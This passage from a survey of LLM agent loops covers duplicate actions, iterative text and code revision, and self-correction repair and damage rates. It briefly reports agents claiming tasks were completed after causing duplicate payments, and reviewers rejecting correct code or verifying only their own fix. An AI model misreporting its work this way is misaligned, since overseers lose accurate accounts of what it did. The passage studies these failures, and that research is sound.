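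Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, moved the check into the harness. At their highest fault level, on a task that included sending a welcome message, 20 per cent of runs had duplicates, compared with 72 per cent for an agent told to retry without checking. They used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Li tried a similar harness and found almost no benefit for Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked on its own.

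### Compensating actions

If the company has already paid twice, it can ask for a refund. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets a completed one. Compensating actions also help when a task fails halfway, such as when an agent books a flight, finds no hotel, and has to cancel the flight. An idempotency key would prevent a duplicate booking but wouldn't cancel the original one.

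A refund does not completely restore the earlier state, and Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still had to pay twice. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot really be reversed. Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, but Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the cases where they had caused a duplicate.

Repeated runs can also get compensation wrong. If two overlapping runs both detect the double payment and each refunds a different payment, the invoice is unpaid again, and the next run may pay it. To prevent this, the refund key would have to identify the overpayment on invoice 1042, because otherwise the refunds would be separate and both valid.

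### Recovery by inspection

*Agency is the New Resilience*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues that an agent's freedom to choose a different action makes it more reliable. It gives examples in which a fixed script would fail. If a service rejects a request because its format has changed, an agent can read the error and correct the request. If a file has moved, the agent can search for it. If an error message contains information the agent needed, the agent can use it and continue. GitHub Next expects the agent to reach the goal, though the steps it takes may vary.

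Idempotency keys solve none of these problems. Li's results support the argument for clear errors. When a service plainly rejected a request or was unavailable, agents caused duplicates in 0.4 per cent of cases. They also completed 99 per cent of tasks in which the service had not carried out the failed request.

An agent can inspect the current state instead of using an idempotency key when its goal is a state it can see in full and nothing else is about to change that state. For example, an agent told to make sure a README has a security section can read the file and stop if the section is there. Inspection isn't enough for "Pay invoice 1042 exactly once", because an earlier payment may be pending without appearing in any record the agent can check. The agent then needs a key, a known limit on how long a payment can take to appear, or help from someone who can see the pending request.

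Correcting a request is also safe only after the service has definitely rejected it. Stripe warns against sending a changed request under a new key until the client knows that the original failed and is no longer running. Even an error message may not show that the original failed. When a service had carried out the action but reported an internal error, Li's stronger models repeated the action in 8 per cent of cases.

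## Text and code polished again and again

Unlike paying an invoice, improving a text has no definite end point, because an agent can always reword another sentence. Several research groups have tested what happens when a language model keeps polishing its own output. In nearly all of their experiments, each round is a fresh run that receives the latest version but none of the earlier ones.

### How quickly the edits shrink

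In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts ten times each. The abstracts came from papers at ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference. In each round, the model received the paper's title, the current abstract and the same instructions.

To measure the size of each revision, they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. They divided it by the length of the longer text:

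Δ(t) = edit distance between V(t) and V(t+1) ÷ length of the longer version.

V(0) is the original abstract, so Δ(0) is the size of the first revision. Replacing 30 characters in a 1,500-character abstract gives Δ = 0.02. By their definition, an abstract has reached a soft fixed point when two revisions in a row each have Δ below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3 per cent.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
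|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that reached a soft fixed point | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average time to reach it, in rounds | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Abstracts with at least one round of no change at all | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average time to the first such round | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 28 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Average Δ in the tenth round | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

Wu and colleagues call a round with no change an exact fixed point, but a later round can still change the text. At default temperature, 22 abstracts changed in the tenth round, and at least 19 of these had already gone through a round without changes. Random sampling explains this. Four abstracts also started changing again at temperature 0, so even at that setting the model evidently did not always produce the same output from the same input.

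For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average size of the revisions:

Δ(t) ≈ A·exp(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070.

Here c is the size of the small edits that continue after the text has settled, A is the amount by which the first revision exceeds c, and k sets how fast that excess shrinks. The curve gives 0.066 for the first revision, 0.030 for the second, 0.016 for the third, 0.011 for the fourth and 0.008 for the sixth. Each round leaves exp(−0.923), or about 40 per cent, of the previous excess. For an abstract of 1,500 characters, the edits shrink from about 98 characters to about ten. The fit is close (R² = 0.990), but the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only ten averages. The actual average in the tenth round, 0.0055, is below c, so c is not a strict lower limit.

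The pattern doesn't seem to depend on an LLM having already polished the abstracts. All 15 abstracts from 2020, before such tools were common, also settled, although their first revision at temperature 0 was larger (0.076 compared with 0.059).

The evidence that the revised abstracts are better is thin. It comes from ten abstracts and one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the original with the first and tenth revisions. The judge chose the tenth revision every time and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. Its average score for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 for the original to 4.1 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. The rise between the first and tenth revisions is surprisingly large, because these abstracts came from the temperature 0 runs, which usually changed little after the first revision. The paper doesn't mention hiding the order of the versions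 from the judge, so knowing the order may have led it to favour the last one. No human expert checked whether the claims in the abstracts were still accurate.

Code settles in a similar way, but less completely. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files from a public collection of textbook algorithms. Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does. They repeated the instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability" for five rounds at temperature 0. The share of unchanged lines rose from 45 per cent in the first round to 76, 86, 89 and finally 92 per cent.

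Peitek and colleagues chose these files because they already followed good practice, yet the first round changed more than half of the lines. Over the five rounds, the average file grew from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73, and from about three methods (named blocks of code) to six. The model also deleted almost all comments inside the code. Some may have been useless, but a comment can record why a programmer fixed a bug in a certain way, which a later run cannot work out from the code alone.

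Each file also had two altered copies, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. Both settled about as fast as the original. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the model steers different versions of a file towards a common form. All three versions did end up with about six methods, but the similarity scores give this conclusion little support. The similarity between the original and the comment-free copy, which started with the same code, fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 after five rounds. The similarity between the original and the copy with meaningless names rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. So the model soon stops making large changes, but the file's form at that point still depends on its starting version.

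### Alternating between two versions

GPT-5.5 could settle partly because its instructions allowed it to leave a good sentence alone. A model told to paraphrase has to change the text every time, so it can't reach a fixed point while following its instructions. The near-cycle about the US Senate filibuster came from experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. All eight tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings.

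Wang and colleagues measure this with a periodicity score, τ, which compares each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2)).

T(i) is version i, and d is the same kind of normalised edit distance that Wu and colleagues use. For the sequence A, B, A, B, every distance in the average is zero, so τ is 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B.

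A text that never changes, a fixed point, would also have a τ of 1, so a high τ indicates a cycle only if neighbouring versions also differ a lot. In one test with a prompt that demanded more variety, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68. Charts comparing every pair of versions show the same alternation, with odd-numbered versions resembling one another and even-numbered versions forming a second group.

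To explain the cycle, Wang and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every word with certainty. They measured how well the model could predict each version from the one before it, and the earlier version from the later one. At first, the step back was much harder to predict than the step forward, because a human had written the original sentence in a way the model would not have. Over the rounds, both steps became easier to predict, until they were almost equally predictable. By then, each of two successive versions was a very likely paraphrase of the other.

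On this account, cycles should appear in any task where one output can lead back to the previous one. Wang and colleagues found high scores for polishing a text (0.86) and for translating between English and Chinese (0.87). The translation result is weaker evidence because the instruction switches direction every round. If each run translated a text into Chinese and back, the same behaviour would be a fixed point. Wang and colleagues do not establish why the return to the previous output becomes so predictable.

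The cycle is hard to break. It persisted when prompts were chosen at random from a set of four and when four different models took turns. Replacing 5 per cent of the words with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Part of the effect comes from the set-up of the main experiment, in which the model wrote ten candidates in each round and the program kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random instead reduced the periodicity.

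Text that cycles between wordings can also keep an error from an earlier round. In one example, a paragraph about Australia says that goods from all over the world are "made right here on our shores". The first paraphrase says only that such products are "available right here". Later versions alternate between "fair compensation" and "fair pay", but none restores the claim about manufacturing.

Code can oscillate in the same way if the prompt directs the model to something it can always change. When Peitek and colleagues added "especially with respect to identifier naming" to their prompt, the model kept renaming variables, methods and classes. Renaming affected an average of about 20 per cent of the lines per round, compared with 5 per cent under the general prompt, and stayed near that level in the last rounds. The average was 30 per cent in the copies without comments. The structure of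 the code hardly changed.

Peitek and colleagues think this happens because several names are about equally plausible and the model has no record of which ones it has already used. It might change "total" to "sum" in one round and back in the next. Their averages do not show how many files returned to exactly the same names, so some of the renaming may have drifted among many names rather than cycled between a few.

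With a third prompt, which emphasised comments, the number of comments changed mostly in the first round and then stayed stable. But in the two altered copies, versions two rounds apart were often more alike than consecutive ones, which suggests the model was changing some lines back and forth.

Repetition also appears when the instruction is simply to change a program. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran chains of 300 LLM mutations. In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional random method did not converge to a similar degree. They also cite work by Perez and colleagues in which LLMs rewrote one another's texts and properties such as toxicity and positivity approached stable values.

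### Vague requests to improve

People often give a model much less guidance than these prompts do. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested requests such as "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it" over 12 turns. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and advanced mathematics. From the second turn on, a model saw only its previous answer and the request to improve it, so it could not check whether a change still met the original task's requirements.

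**Ideas.** To detect repetition, Javaji and colleagues measured the share of two- and three-word phrases in each answer that had not appeared in earlier turns. After repeated requests to "make it better", 5 per cent of the phrases in Llama's twelfth answer were new, compared with 77 per cent for Claude. Llama's answers also grew longer as they became more repetitive.

In one series, Claude was repeatedly asked to make an idea about ocean currents more novel and surprising, and it kept producing new phrases long after it had stopped producing usable research ideas. The first answer proposed swarms of small sensors that follow the currents. The third involved quantum-entangled organisms, and the tenth described the ocean as deleted browser history. By the third turn, a judge model's score for originality had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its score for feasibility had fallen from 5 to 1.

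**Code.** When prompted to "make it better", Claude's programs averaged 2.5 times their original length by the second turn, 26 times by the fourth and 44 times by the fifth, then stayed between 43 and 49 times. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests on the first turn, up to 90 per cent in one condition, but their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate this collapse. A limit of 10,000 tokens per answer could have cut off the longest programs, stopping their growth and making them fail. The tests may also have required particular variable names or outputs, which a model could easily change when it was no longer shown the task.

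Peitek and colleagues found far less damage when they allowed for such changes. They had usable tests for 154 of their files. Before running the tests, they reversed renamings where possible, and they manually reviewed the failures. Across all versions, 1,070 of 59,489 tests (1.8 per cent) failed, and the average pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The real errors usually affected unusual cases, such as empty input, and later rounds occasionally fixed them. Loops that edit correct programs only for readability can therefore break them and later repair them.

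One math problem in the study by Javaji and colleagues links any two numbers from 1 to n whose sum is a perfect square. The task depends on finding when these links connect all the numbers. With n = 13, the numbers 2, 7 and 9 are cut off from the rest. Adding 14 connects them, because 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25, so the answer is 14.

Claude answered 15 in its first two turns, then gave the correct answer, with explicit paths, from the third turn to the sixth. In the seventh turn it claimed that the numbers up to 14 were not connected, and it defended 15 with new arguments until the end. The request to improve the solution gave no evidence against the correct answer, but it may have encouraged Claude to change something.

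More rounds sometimes improved the mathematics. Averaged over all prompts, Claude's accuracy rose from 32 to 45 per cent over the 12 turns. Asking the models to elaborate on each step worked best, with final accuracies of 76 per cent for Claude and 82 per cent for Llama. It is hard to believe that a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B solved that many olympiad-level problems and did better than Claude, and the Gemini model that graded the answers may have been too generous. Still, the result suggests that asking for missing steps can expose an error, whereas asking for a "better" solution gives the model no indication of what is wrong.

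### How much the instruction decides

Tacheny used one small model to test the effect of the instruction. In the loop described earlier, the model rewrote a sentence about music 50 times to make it slightly more natural, and mostly stayed within one cluster of meaning. Tacheny then kept the starting sentence, model and temperature the same, but told the model to summarise the text and negate its main idea.

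In the rewriting loop, consecutive texts had an average similarity above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the later texts stayed at about 0.75 similarity to the original. In the negation loop, consecutive texts averaged below 0.5, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. By step 3 the subject had changed from music to human thought, and by step 7 to the nature of reality. Tacheny's method found no clusters in this loop and classed it as exploratory, meaning it wanders without settling or cycling.

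The sentences themselves look more like a cycle. From step 20 to step 50, they alternate between presenting reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic (even steps) and as fixed, objective or ordered (odd steps). For example, the sentence at step 35 calls reality "an objective, unchanging truth", and the next calls it "merely a subjective interpretation". Tacheny's method identifies periods in which each text resembles the one before, so it cannot detect alternation between opposites. Comparing texts two steps apart, as Wang and colleagues do, might have revealed it.

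The rewriting loop also changed the meaning, although the instruction was to preserve it exactly. The original sentence was about music connecting people "across cultures and generations", which had become "across cultures and time zones" by step 50.

Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, determines how a loop behaves. The experiment shows that the instruction matters, but it used only one model and one sequence per instruction, so it cannot rule out the model's influence. Results from Javaji and colleagues suggest that both matter. When they asked models to refine an idea, Llama's answers had almost stopped changing in meaning by the twelfth turn, with an average change of 0.006 between turns. Claude's average change was still 0.068, about 11 times as large.

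Wu's abstracts settled while the texts in Wang's polishing test alternated, and either the model or the instruction could be responsible. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and the bare instruction "Please polish the following text". Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a much newer model, and told it to revise only for a genuine improvement, keep sentences that were already optimal and avoid needless synonyms. They did not try GPT-5.5 without those rules. The best evidence for the instruction's influence comes from Peitek and colleagues, who found that with the same model and files, adding a few words to the instruction made a loop that otherwise settled keep renaming.

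### Stopping when the edits become small

Wu and colleagues suggest using edit size to decide when to stop revising. After each round, the harness computes Δ and the change in word count, and it stops once both have been below their thresholds for two rounds in a row. On their fitted curve, Δ first falls below 0.02 at the third revision and stays below it at the fourth, so the harness would stop after four rounds instead of ten. The rule takes little compute and doesn't use the model to decide when the text is finished.

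A check that compares each new version only with the previous one cannot stop a cycle, because consecutive versions in a cycle keep differing. A harness can detect a cycle by also comparing each new version with older ones, as Peitek and colleagues did in their analysis. If the new version closely matches the one from two rounds ago but differs from the last one, further rounds will probably repeat the same changes.

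The rule also treats all characters as equally important. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, changing "95%" to "59%" gives a Δ of 0.0013, far below the threshold. Small edits can also add up. If the harness restarts its count every night, an agent can make two small edits a night indefinitely without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original would reveal this drift, including some of the gradual content loss that can occur over long chains of edits.

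The largest changes come in the first round, before the rule can take effect. In the Java experiment, the first round changed 55 per cent of the lines in files that needed little or no improvement. A harness that keeps every version can undo such changes, but needs a way to decide which version is best. For code, it can run the tests after each round and return the latest version that passes.

Without such a check, a stable answer can look like a finished one. In the mathematics example, Claude gave the same wrong answer, 15, for the last six turns, so a harness that stopped when the answer no longer changed would have returned it. If the harness had checked after the fourth or fifth turn, it could by luck have stopped at 14.

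## Bug-fixing without tests

Researchers can judge bug-fixing more strictly than polishing, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiments, only the researchers had the tests. The models had to decide from the code alone whether anything was wrong, much like a nightly agent reviewing a project without tests.

### Repair and damage rates

Wang-Lin and colleagues chose 20 programming-competition problems at random, and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each. The programs were typically about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem, an average of 23. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, then looked for bugs in each program for up to 100 runs.

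In each run, the model received the current program and a warning that it "may or may not contain bugs". It did not see earlier versions or the problem the program was supposed to solve. If a program counted the days in a period, the model could not know whether it should include the last day.

The researchers compared two ways of editing. In whole-file editing, the model writes out the complete corrected program. In search-and-replace editing, it describes the program in a few sentences, names the most important bug, quotes the lines to change and supplies new ones. The harness then substitutes the new lines for the old. If the model finds no bug, it can write "None".

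The table gives the repair rate (α) and the damage rate (β) of a single run, both under greedy decoding:

| | α, loops that began correct | β, loops that began correct | α, loops that began incorrect | β, loops that began incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, search-and-replace | 0.062 | 0.293 | 0.023 | 0.261 |
| Gemini, whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | 0.041 | 0.424 | 0.004 | 0.440 |
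| Qwen, whole file | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

A loop that begins with a correct program can still have a repair rate, because one run may break the program and a later run fix it. The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in every case except Gemini's whole-file edits to programs that were incorrect at the start.

In loops that began with a correct program, search-and-replace edits at a temperature of 0.7 still broke correct programs in about a fifth of runs. For whole-file edits, the damage rate fell to about 1.5%. This drop may reflect when the loops stopped, rather than random sampling making whole-file edits safer. The greedy loops stopped as soon as a program reappeared, while the sampled loops could continue for 100 runs, so a program that settled early would have added many uneventful runs to the average.

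### A model with two states

These two rates are enough for a simple forecast. Suppose that a share p of the programs is correct before a run. The run breaks a fraction β of them, which leaves p(1 − β), and repairs a fraction α of the rest, which adds (1 − p)α. The next share is therefore

p′ = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

If every program starts out correct, Gemini's search-and-replace edits (α = 0.062, β = 0.293) leave 1 − 0.293 = 0.707, or 71 per cent, correct after one run. After two runs, the share is 0.707 × 0.707 + 0.293 × 0.062 = 0.518, or 52 per cent.

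The share stops changing when runs break as many programs as they repair, so that pβ = (1 − p)α. Solving for p gives the long-run share:

α ÷ (α + β) = 0.062 ÷ 0.355 = 17 per cent.

Each run multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − α − β, here 0.645, so after ten runs the share is down to 18 per cent. The limit doesn't depend on the starting share. Even when the share has settled at 17 per cent, each run still breaks about 5 per cent of all the programs and repairs a different 5 per cent.

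One more run raises the share only if it repairs more programs than it breaks, which requires

α ÷ β > p ÷ (1 − p).

In this example α ÷ β is 0.21, so another run helps only if fewer than 17 per cent of the programs are correct.

The right-hand side grows quickly as the share of correct programs rises. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the repair rate must exceed 3 times the damage rate when 75 per cent of the answers are correct, and 19 times when 95 per cent are. A repair rate can't exceed 1, so in the second case no model can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

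The effect of revision depends heavily on how many answers are already correct. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models, which answered questions and then revised their answers once without new information. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 19 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. On yes/no questions about short texts, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers, but changed only 5 per cent of its correct ones to wrong ones. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 percentage points and the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17 per cent correct and the larger one at 89 per cent. With the same rates, the smaller model would have lost about 14 points if it had started at 90 per cent.

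### Why the rates do not stay constant

The two-state model assumes that every correct program is equally easy to break and every incorrect one equally easy to repair, regardless of how it reached that state. It can still predict accuracy well. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation for models that are given a question again with their last answer. They measured both rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models, whose accuracy generally rose in these tests.

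The model gives inconsistent results for Wang-Lin's programs. If its assumptions held, the rates would not depend on whether a loop began with a correct program. But for Gemini's whole-file edits, the rates from loops that began correct give a long-run share of correct programs of 20 per cent, while the rates from loops that began incorrect give 58 per cent. It would be very strange if starting with broken programs led to more correct ones, and Wang-Lin and colleagues report that only a minority of the incorrect programs ever passed. The figures of 71, 52 and 17 per cent therefore illustrate how the equation works but are not a reliable forecast for these programs.

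One reason is that some programs are easier for the model to break than others. Imagine 100 correct programs, of which 50 are so clear that the model never touches them, while each of the other 50 has a 50 per cent chance of being broken in each run. Suppose the model never repairs anything. On average, the first run breaks 25 of the 100 programs, a damage rate of 25 per cent. The second breaks 12 or 13 of the remaining 75, or about 17 per cent. The damage rate falls because many of the fragile programs are already broken, although no program has become safer. With a constant rate of 25 per cent, the equation predicts that every program eventually breaks, but 50 survive.

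With greedy decoding, once the model has answered "None" to a program, it will give the same answer every time, so that program's damage rate is zero. Another program may be in a cycle that breaks it every second run.

The rates can also rise. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less and less able to recognise correct answers that stayed in the loop.

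Wang-Lin and colleagues also pooled all the runs in each loop, so a program that kept changing for 40 runs counted far more than one that settled immediately. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe a related problem in comparing two kinds of loop. The kind of loop affects which programs become correct, so the later damage rates refer to different sets of programs.

One study froze a correct and an incorrect version of each program and started every comparison from those. In one such test, Qwen2.5-14B received 27 correct programs five times each. When it also received up-to-date test results, it broke 4 of the 135 copies. When the test results came from an earlier, incorrect version of the program, it broke 34. The model could have returned the code unchanged, but the outdated results often led it to edit code that no longer had the reported bug.

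### Why small edits cycle more

All the greedy loops that Wang-Lin and colleagues classified ended in a fixed point, a cycle, or output that had degenerated into repetition. Some search-and-replace loops reached a fixed point because the model misquoted the code it was trying to replace, and others because it described a bug but then replaced the lines with identical ones. Only the answer "None" meant that the model found nothing to fix.

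Search-and-replace edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits, and the loops took more runs to settle. With both methods, some cycles included both correct and incorrect versions of the same program.

In one cycle of length two, Gemini edited a line that multiplies a number by the length of part of an internet address. The line originally used l − k + 1 as the length. Gemini explained that the length should be l − k + 1, but changed it to l − k. In the next run, it argued against l − k + 1, which the line no longer used, but changed l − k back to l − k + 1. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations might well find it convincing.

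Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the methods. The first is that a model that rewrites the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while a model that changes a few lines at a time may have to make up for one edit with another in a later run, and the program may be wrong in between. The second, more speculative reason is that the model may be working toward only one of the many correct ways to write the program. It can produce that version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it edits somebody else's version piece by piece, it may mistake unfamiliar but correct code for a bug.

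The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of edit size. The search-and-replace prompt asked for one bug at a time, which alone would spread the same changes over more runs. It also asked for an explanation first, which the whole-file prompt did not. To check the effect of the explanation, the researchers tested a whole-file version that included one. They attribute the cycles and longer loops to the small edits, but they did not test search-and-replace edits that fix several bugs in one run.

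### Suppressing the search for bugs

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-7B for what causes it to classify code as buggy. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers asked Qwen whether various programs contained a bug and selected those for which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 0.9. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a steering vector, a direction that should correspond to "this code is buggy".

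They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model was fixing bugs:

steered activations = activations + γ × vector.

A positive γ makes the language model more likely to treat a program as buggy, and a negative γ makes it less likely. With γ = −0.5, Qwen stopped editing altogether, so it broke no correct programs and repaired no incorrect ones. In the two-state model, α and β are then both zero, so every program is a fixed point and the share of correct programs does not change.

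With γ = 0.5, the loops lasted slightly longer, but in its edits the model began to quote code that wasn't in the file. The harness could not apply those edits, so many loops ended early.

Steering with the vector changed how Qwen responded to two tiny programs. The first correctly prints "Hello, World!". With positive steering, Qwen called it correct and then objected to a "deprecated namespace". The second prints "Hello, Word!". Qwen normally corrected the typo, but with negative steering it said that the text was right.

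The vector therefore seems to represent the model's belief that there is a bug, whether or not there is one. Changing it makes the model more or less likely to edit, but doesn't help it tell good code from bad. To raise the long-run share, a change has to raise α relative to β, and this experiment moved both to zero. Changing the vector might still be useful for a project whose code is nearly all correct, although not running the agent would have the same effect with less compute.

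### Self-correction without outside feedback

Researchers had already seen the same problem with questions instead of code. By 2023, several papers had reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model therefore never had a chance to change a correct answer, which sets β to zero.

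Huang and colleagues then tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has to rely on its own judgement. It answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
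| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The largest drop came on multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options often looked relevant too, so asking the model to look for problems could push it towards another option.

These totals don't determine the two rates, but Reitich works out the possible range of each. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 maths problems correctly at first and 183 after one review. It had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. Its damage rate was therefore between 4 and 9 per cent, while its repair rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

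A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that self-correction works well when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. It found no convincing evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks with only their own feedback.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same two-state model and threshold as a rule for when to stop. They tested seven models on maths and reasoning questions. o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three had damage rates below 0.5 per cent. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

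The 0.5 per cent boundary fits the models and questions tested, but the threshold depends on the starting accuracy. With a damage rate of 0.5 per cent, the repair rate needed to break even is 1.5 per cent when 75 per cent of answers start out correct, and 9.5 per cent when 95 per cent do.

Liu and Meng also changed the prompt to make the model first check whether its answer was wrong. GPT-4o-mini's damage rate fell from 2 per cent to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The gain is tiny because the prompt stopped the damage without making the model much better at repairs. Liu and Meng suspect that better repairs would require further training.

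A prompt like this does not help on every task. Huang and colleagues tried one that asked Llama 2 to verify its answer. Accuracy after one review was 58.0 per cent instead of 43.5 on the maths problems, but 24.0 instead of 37.5 on common-sense questions. Zhang compared five revision prompts on 11 models and found that all five lowered average accuracy on the yes/no questions. A neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed the model to change its answer corrected fewer answers than they made wrong.

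Extra information can do harm too. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received material written by another model, it broke 100. A rate measured with one prompt and one set of inputs may therefore not predict the rate in a different setup well, even with the same model.

Better models don't necessarily have higher repair rates either. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68 per cent of its errors within three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected about 20 per cent. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which are easy to find. DeepSeek made fewer errors, but a larger share of them came from misunderstanding the problem. A stronger model therefore starts with a higher p, which raises the threshold, and its remaining mistakes are harder to repair.

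### Newer models with a written requirement

The best evidence on newer models comes from code review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often rejected correct programs, especially when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated that study with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked for a fix and scored by the original method, they rejected 20 per cent of the programs labelled correct, compared with 61 per cent for the older models.

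Farrag also ran the proposed fixes, so it is possible to estimate both rates. After removing programs with doubtful labels, the study had 424 correct and 612 buggy programs, all short. Suppose that a harness applies the fix whenever a model rejects a program and otherwise leaves the program alone. Across the six models:

- 3,391 of 3,672 reviews of buggy programs produced a fix that passed the tests, a repair rate of about 92 per cent.
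- 71 of 2,544 reviews of correct programs produced a fix that failed or did not run, a damage rate of about 3 per cent.

At these rates, one round helps unless more than 97 per cent of the programs are already correct. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, a round repairs about nine and breaks two or three, leaving about 97 correct. The threshold for Gemini's small edits was 17 per cent.

Better models are only one possible reason for this difference. Farrag's models received a written description of what each program should do, which Wang-Lin's did not. Many of Farrag's bugs were deliberate changes to working code, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes in a competitor's failed solution. Some of the tests were weak, and on the two strongest test suites 85 per cent of the fixes passed, compared with 93 per cent overall. Farrag also measured only one round. The two-state model would predict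 a stable share of 97 per cent after many rounds, but it has the same weakness as before, since the programs still broken after the first round may be the hardest to repair.

Some of the rejections were justified, since Farrag eventually found real faults in 79 of the 424 "correct" programs, such as wrong results for very large numbers. Hidden tests can also miss bugs in Wang-Lin's programs, so some of the bugs their models reported in correct programs may have been real. Missed bugs don't explain the high damage rates, because a program counted as damaged only if it had passed all its tests before the edit and failed at least one afterwards.

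Larger models rejected fewer correct programs. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 4 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. But newer models still make needless corrections. *ExeCRE* (2026) tested existing self-correction methods on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that they criticised many programs that were already correct. With one method, the share of correct programs stayed below its starting level in every round.

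Being able to run code did not prevent false alarms either. Farrag gave 300 of the programs to a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never checked whether the original had the bug it reported.

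## Revision against an exact checker

The bug-fixing models often broke correct programs because they could not tell that the programs were correct. A verifier can settle that question and stop the loop once the work is right. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well language models revise a text when a program checks every draft and lists everything still wrong with it. They gave 19 models three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each:

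- Length tasks ask for an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and for a few required words or phrases.
- Word-placement tasks ask for certain words, sometimes at certain positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Sentence tasks ask for a certain number of sentences, and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence.

The length targets come from human-written texts, and each of the other cases includes a human-written text that passes the check, so a passing answer exists for every case that a model fails.

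### One round of a word-count task

Suppose the model has to explain in exactly 60 words how to repot a plant, using the words "drainage", "roots" and "spring". Its first draft has 67 words and doesn't mention spring. One round then goes like this:

1. The checker counts the words and searches for the required ones.
2. It reports a length of 67 words, a target of 60, seven words to delete and one missing word, "spring".
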